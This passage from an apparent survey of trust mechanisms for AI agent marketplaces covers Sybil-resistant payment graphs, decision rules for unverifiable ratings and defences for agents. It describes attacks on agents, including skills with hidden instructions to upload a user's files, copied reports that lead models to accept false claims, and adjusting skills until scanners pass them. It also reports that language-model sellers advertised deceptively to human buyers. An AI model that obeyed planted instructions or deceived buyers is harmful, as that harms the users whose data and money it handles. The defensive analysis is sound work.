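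3. Good feedback releases the capacity and adds the price to the direct link from buyer to provider. Neutral feedback only releases the capacity, and bad feedback destroys it. Silence until the deadline counts as neutral.

In the small example, suppose honest agents pay 12 to one of the attacker's accounts and 8 to another. Both links are now fully reserved, so the program refuses any further payment to the attacker's accounts. If both buyers complain, the attacker keeps the 20 but can't get any more through those links. In general, at any time t,

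F(t) ≤ C(t)

Here C is the total capacity of all links from honest agents to attackers. F is the most that honest agents can lose on payments still awaiting feedback and on any further payments the program would allow at that moment.

The bound doesn't limit total losses over time. If buyers don't notice a fraud before the deadline, the program releases the capacity and the attacker can use it again. The bound also covers only the payment, but a $1 tool that secretly copies a user's email can do far more than $1 of damage.

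Zhang and colleagues added up to 10,000 Sybil identities to test networks. Under two simpler rules, which based payment limits on a provider's total good ratings or total sales, the amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of identities. Under AgentValve, it didn't grow. This shows that the program enforces its limit, but the researchers kept the links from honest agents fixed, so they didn't test how many links real attackers would get.

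A malicious buyer can also attack by paying through honest agents' links and then complaining, which destroys capacity that honest buyers need. AgentValve limits the damage because a buyer gets links to honest agents only by buying from them and leaving good feedback, and every false complaint uses up some of those links' capacity. It also caps each path at H links, so each dollar the attacker has paid to honest agents can destroy at most H − 1 dollars of capacity between them. If H is 6, purchases of $100 can destroy at most $500 of capacity. In a network built from real Ethereum payments, the average damage never exceeded $3.60 per dollar, even with longer paths.

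The attacker's real cost may be much lower than what it pays, because it receives services in return and keeps the links even after a refund. It can also block honest buyers without complaining, by holding reserved capacity until the deadline and then reserving it again. Zhang and colleagues suggest ways to reduce this but leave the problem to future work.

### How many payments would go through

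AgentValve's reported cost is about $0.04 to $0.21 per payment in the simplest case, where the buyer has a direct link to the provider. At the same prices, a single path of eight links costs about $0.11 to $0.56, and feedback costs a few cents more. Even in the simplest case, the cost would add 4% to 21% to the price of a $1 translation.

A bigger obstacle is that most agents have no path to one another. Zhang and colleagues built their Ethereum network from payments between owners of registered agents from late January to early August 2026, treating every payment as a satisfactory purchase. It had 1,055 owners and 1,628 links, and only 1.8% of possible buyer–seller pairs had any path between them. They then tried payments of up to about $12 between 100 pairs that did have one:

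| Limits on the route | Payments that went through |
|---|---|
| One path of up to 2 links | 13% |
| Four paths of up to 6 links | 41% |
| Eight paths of up to 10 links | 50% |

Another 44% failed under any limits because the links had too little capacity. If half of the payments between connected pairs go through, a payment between two owners chosen at random will succeed only about 1% of the time. Removing the network's five most important links cut off about 30% of the connected pairs. In artificial networks with six links per agent, nearly every payment went through when the program allowed several long paths.

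Real buyers don't choose sellers at random. About 87% of the payments in the Ethereum data were repeats between the same two owners, who would normally have a direct link. However, buyers need a trust system least in these cases, because they already know the seller.

### Where the trust comes from

EigenTrust and AgentValve depend on whoever chooses the trusted participants. Kamvar and colleagues suggest choosing very few, such as the network's designers, and leave better methods to later research. AgentValve assumes that the trusted participants are honest, but a dishonest one could extend large links to attackers. Bazaar avoids this dependence by starting from each buyer's own purchases, but a new buyer has no purchases to start from.

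Newcomers pay for their lack of connections in different ways:

- In Bazaar, a friend can vouch for a newcomer by risking the friend's own links. Alternatively, the newcomer can deposit $100 and get links worth $100, and the deposit is refundable if nothing goes wrong.
- In AgentValve, a new provider pays a $100 fee for $100 of capacity and never gets it back. A thief who takes $100 and loses the capacity only breaks even, but an honest provider has to earn the fee back.
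- EigenTrust gives 10% of downloads to users with no reputation. An attacker with thousands of new accounts could take nearly all of that share, so Kamvar and colleagues recommend making accounts costly to open.
- SumUp can't count the votes of people to whom nobody links. On Digg, about 85% of users were outside the well-connected core, though they cast only 12% of the votes.

All of these guarantees are weak if honest users link freely to attackers. Tran and colleagues assume that links take human effort to form, as friendships do. A purchase-based link is easier to get because any provider that delivers something acceptable earns one. Suppose 1,000 agents each buy a $5 service and automatically leave good feedback when they receive an answer. The provider then has $5,000 worth of links, even if no one checked the work.

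Agents have no connections of their own, but they could use their owners', such as a company's list of approved suppliers or a person's past purchases. An established marketplace may have enough of these connections. Sales on eBay linked active users well enough for Bazaar to approve at least 95% of their good purchases. New agent markets have far fewer connections. The 1,055 owners in the Ethereum data formed 137 separate groups, the largest with 213 members. A buyer in one group can't pay a seller in another through AgentValve until a trusted participant links them or somebody risks dealing outside the system.

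## Decision rules for an agent that cannot verify a score

An agent often has no chain of trust to a seller, and the platform shows it only a score that the seller could have bought. The agent must then decide how much to trust the score and how much to risk on it.

### The cap on doubtful evidence

If all ratings are honest, a good seller is about 22 times as likely as a bad one to get eight positives in ten. Now suppose some bad sellers can imitate a good record, by buying ratings or by behaving well until they have one. Let L be the likelihood ratio when all ratings are honest, q the share of bad sellers that imitate, and g the chance that a good seller ends up with this record.

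An imitator also gets the record with probability g, and any other bad seller gets it with probability g/L. For a bad seller picked at random, the chance is q × g + (1 − q) × g/L. Dividing g by this gives the true likelihood ratio:

1 / (q + (1 − q)/L)

More ratings of the same kind increase L but don't change q, so the ratio never exceeds 1/q. If one in ten bad sellers can imitate a good record, a good record can't favour "good" by more than 10 to 1, however many ratings it contains.

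Suppose a purchase gains the user $10 if the seller is good and loses $50 if the seller is bad, and the two are equally likely before the agent sees the score. The purchase pays off on average only if the odds that the seller is good are better than 5 to 1.

| Share of bad sellers that imitate (q) | Odds after eight positives in ten | Best possible odds with more ratings | Average result of buying |
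|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22 to 1 | No limit | +$7.39 |
| 10% | 7.1 to 1 | 10 to 1 | +$2.59 |
| 50% | 1.9 to 1 | 2 to 1 | −$10.60 |

The agent should buy in the first two cases and decline in the third, where even a million ratings would leave the odds at 2 to 1. It only needs to know whether q is below a threshold, which is about 16% when eight of ten ratings are positive and 20% with unlimited ratings.

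A perfect record can even count against a seller. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analysed police line-ups in which witnesses pick out a suspect. It assumed that 1% of line-ups are so biased that witnesses choose the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. After the first few identifications, each further one makes it more likely that the line-up was biased, and the probability of guilt falls.

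A longer run of unanimous praise can make a seller less likely to be good. Suppose a tenth of bad sellers buy praise so that all their ratings are positive, while good sellers please 70% of buyers and the other bad sellers please 40%. Three positive ratings out of three favour "good" by 2.2 to 1, but ten out of ten favour "bad" by 3.5 to 1, because good sellers rarely please ten buyers in a row. This reasoning fails in markets with inflated scores, where many honest sellers have perfect records. It can also miss a careful cheat who leaves a few complaints in place.

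### Limiting the loss

An agent that can't improve its odds can still risk less money. It should risk at most the gain multiplied by the odds. For a $10 gain, that limit is $220 when nobody imitates, $71 when q is 10% and $19 when q is 50%. If a refund guarantee cut the possible loss from $50 to $15, the purchase would be worth making even in the table's worst case. Trust graphs set a similar limit but base it on the buyer's own connections.

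Lei and colleagues cite some evidence that outside guarantees help. In one earlier experiment, language models selling to human buyers advertised deceptively when ratings were the only check on them. When the models could stake money on their claims, they deceived buyers less, and honest sellers earned more.

Even with a limit on each purchase, a dishonest seller can take the maximum from each of a thousand agents. A company that runs many agents therefore needs to limit their combined spending with each seller.

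For software, where price is a poor measure of the possible loss, restricting what the product can access matters more. For example, an agent can let a calendar tool read the calendar but not the user's email.

Suppose a useful tool is worth $10 and a malicious one would cost the user $10,000. To break even, the agent needs odds of 1,000 to 1 that a tool is useful. If 1% of tools are malicious, the odds start at 99 to 1, so the ratings must provide a likelihood ratio of about 10. No number of good ratings can do that unless fewer than about a tenth of malicious tools can imitate a good record.

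### Small trial purchases

An agent knows its own experience with a seller is genuine. In the case where q is 50% and the odds that the seller is good are 1.9 to 1, if good sellers handle 70% of small orders well and bad ones 40%, three successful small orders in a row raise the odds to about 10 to 1, enough to justify the main order.

Trials have to be cheap, though. Suppose an agent places the main order only after three good trials and gives up after the first bad one. It gains about $1.15 on average before paying for the trials. It runs about two trials on average, so it comes out ahead only if each costs less than about 58 cents.

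Some cheats will fill small orders honestly to win large ones, much as eBay sellers built up good records before their final sales. If half of the bad sellers do this, three good trials raise the odds only to 3.2 to 1. Further trials can't raise them above 3.8 to 1, because the cap applies to the trials too. It would help if the seller couldn't tell a trial from an ordinary order.

Trials also miss rare or hidden harm. A tool that steals from one user in a hundred at random has a 37% chance of passing a hundred trials, even if the agent would notice every theft.

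### Sources that fail independently

Good records on three review sites can justify a purchase even when no number of ratings on a single site would. If the record on each site favours "good" by 1.9 to 1 and the sites fail independently, the three together favour it by about 7 to 1. But if the same bad sellers have faked their records on all three, the odds stay at about 1.9 to 1. The agent therefore needs to know where each report came from.

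Bara (2026) proved in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* that an agent generally can't tell from reports alone whether they come from independent sources. Two reviews may match because two buyers had the same problem, or differ because a seller had a language model reword one of them. In Bara's experiments, a language model read documents and reported estimates. With one report, the calculated range contained the true value 94% of the time. When 32 reports from the same source were combined as if they were independent, the range was much too narrow and contained the true value only 26% of the time.

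In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) tested whether models mistake copies for confirmation. They gave four models false claims about invented people, supported by reports from invented news outlets. The table shows how often each model accepted the claims.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies, with a note that they share a source | Three rewordings | Three rewordings, with a note |
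|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% | 57% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% | 36% |

The two small models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, were much more likely to accept a claim after seeing copies of it, and the note about copies didn't significantly change that. Llama 3.2 never accepted a claim when all three copies came from one outlet, but an attacker could get around this by posting the same text on several sites. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note, but without a note it accepted every claim that came in three different wordings.

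Removing copies before the model saw them worked better. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into 15,084 real news articles and used software to pass the model only one report from each group of apparent copies. Without this step, phi4 accepted 57% to 67% of the false claims. With it, phi4 accepted 9% when the reports were copies, 14% when they were rewrites and 34% when the rewrites included invented details. The step also reduced acceptance of true claims, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 for Llama 3.2. It doesn't stop separate outlets from agreeing to tell the same lie without copying one another.

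Counting each source only once can also discard good evidence. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gave models six reports on a yes-or-no question, three from each of two sources. Each report was right 65% of the time, and the prompt explained how closely reports from the same source were related. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth three independent reports if their errors are unrelated, but only one if they are copies. If their errors are partly related, they are worth something in between, which was about 1.7 or 1.3 reports in this test.

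When the errors were unrelated, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probabilities without help. When told to count each source once, they followed the instruction, and their answers were typically off by about 21 percentage points. A weaker model, GPT-6 Luna, improved slightly with the same instruction. An agent should therefore discount reports it has reason to think are copies, but it should not discount reports just because they share a website.

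Asking other agents for a second opinion may add little, because models' errors are correlated. In the experiments in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that read the same feed accepted rumours more than half of the time, both when they took a majority vote and when a judge with access to the original material reviewed their answers.

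### Inspecting the item itself

Unlike headphones bought online, a skill can be inspected before the agent commits to it, and reading its text gives the agent evidence that doesn't depend on ratings. According to *SkillGate* (2026), several common ways of installing skills involve no security screening before the skill's text reaches the agent. Written instructions can be as dangerous as code. For example, a skill for summarising spreadsheets could include an instruction to upload the user's file somewhere for "validation".

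*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested six programs that look for malicious skills. The best overall was skill-vetter, a set of instructions that an agent follows to review a skill's files. With the model Qwen3.6, it missed 7.0% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 6.3% of harmless ones.

A harmless skill is about 13 times as likely to pass the review as a malicious one (93.7% versus 7.0%). In the example with the $10,000 loss, a pass raises the odds that the tool is harmless from 99 to 1 to about 1,300 to 1, so the agent could install it without looking at its ratings. In a registry of 10,000 skills with 100 malicious ones, about 7 malicious skills would pass. The review would also flag about 620 harmless skills, nearly seven for every malicious one it caught.

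Real attackers may get through more often than they did in the tests. Results varied widely with the test set and the model. On one set of skills from public registries, one program, AI-Infra-Guard, scored 0.79 with Qwen3.6 but only 0.16 with DeepSeek-V4, on a scale where 1 means no errors. The tests also left out skills that were risky without being malicious, or whose purpose was unclear. All six programs are open source, so an attacker can keep adjusting a skill until it passes.

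Many of the mistakes were failures of judgement. Some programs flagged any skill that handled passwords, even when the skill needed them to do its job. Others detected an attack but rated it as minor or dismissed it. Yang and colleagues rewrote skill-vetter's instructions to address these mistakes, and its score improved in eight of nine tests.

A skill that is safe alone can also be dangerous in combination with others, for example if one reads private files and another sends messages. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) reports that most scanners check skills one at a time, so an agent would have to review each new skill together with the ones it already has.

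### Filters and warnings

A filter that removes fake reviews or flags cheats would lower q. In the purchase example with q at 50%, it would have to catch about 65% of the imitators, without rejecting any good sellers, before the agent should buy. The shared-reviewer classifier caught 83% of cheats and wrongly flagged 12% of other products, so the odds that a seller that passed it is good would be about 8 to 1. However, a single agent usually lacks the data to run it.

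Filters that rely on the text alone have less evidence to use. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) concludes that neither people nor machines can distinguish model-written fake reviews from real ones. *SCI-Defense* (2026) describes a filter that catches most listings that argue for their own selection and flags about 1% of others. It doesn't reliably catch listings that exaggerate or sound falsely certain, and the paper calls for fact checks for those. Hou and colleagues tested an adapted version of the filter against invented claims in every review. With GPT-5.5, the worst-ranked product still rose 32 places, compared with 40 without a defence.

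In the tests described earlier, an instruction to be careful helped GPT-4o resist a false sales claim but did little against invented claims in reviews.

### When to ask the user

Asking the user is worthwhile when the answer could change the decision and the stakes justify the interruption. Asking whether a rating looks genuine would add little, because people could hardly tell which Amazon products had bought reviews. Users know more about their own requirements, how much a bad purchase would cost them, and whether they have dealt with the seller before.

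The agent also has to recognise when it is unsure. Metales and colleagues repeated some of their tests with "Unsure" as a third answer. Given one report of a false claim, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "True" only 11% of the time, down from 64% when it had to choose between true and false. But three copies of the report raised that to 59%, and three reworded versions raised it to 100%. An agent that asks only when it is unsure may therefore fail to ask when an attacker has supplied several matching reports.

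### What suspicion costs

Distrust hurts honest sellers, especially new ones. If q is 50%, a newcomer with eight positive ratings out of ten looks less than twice as good as one with no ratings, so newcomers have little reason to earn good ratings. Scanners can hurt honest developers in a similar way. Yang and colleagues found that one scanner used by ClawHub advised against installing 45.8% of the skills it had checked there. An agent could reserve part of its budget for small purchases from newcomers, which would also produce honest ratings for later buyers.

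An agent that ignores ratings may rely on a worse cue instead. In the tests by Cherep and colleagues, price had more influence on choices when ratings had less. Buecheler and colleagues found that GPT-4o chose the first product listed in 56% of trials overall, and in about 65% when the descriptions gave it little useful information. A platform can sell the first place on the list, so an agent that rejects a doubtful score may instead choose a product because its seller paid for that place.

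Attackers can adapt to any fixed rule. If agents trust sellers that score well on three sites, attackers will buy ratings on all three. If agents never risk more than $50 on an unknown seller, attackers will charge $49. Varying the checks unpredictably makes them harder to prepare for, but it doesn't help if the attacker can pass them all.

The hardest number to obtain is q. It is a share of bad sellers, so published estimates of how many reviews are fake don't supply it. A company with many agents could estimate it from its own purchases. Suppose that half of all sellers are good, and that 12 of 100 purchases from sellers with eight positives in ten turn out badly because the seller was bad. That suggests a q of about 10%, but sampling error alone makes anything from about 3% to 21% plausible, and that range includes the 16% at which the agent should stop buying. The estimate would also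 be too low if some of the harm went unnoticed.

An agent that is unsure of q should average the possible values of q, not the resulting odds. If q is equally likely to be 0% or 50%, its average is 25%, which gives odds of 3.5 to 1, so the agent should decline. Averaging the odds for the two cases, 22 to 1 and 1.9 to 1, would give about 12 to 1 and wrongly lead the agent to buy. The agent should also keep updating its estimate of q, because imitating a good record becomes more profitable as more agents rely on such records.
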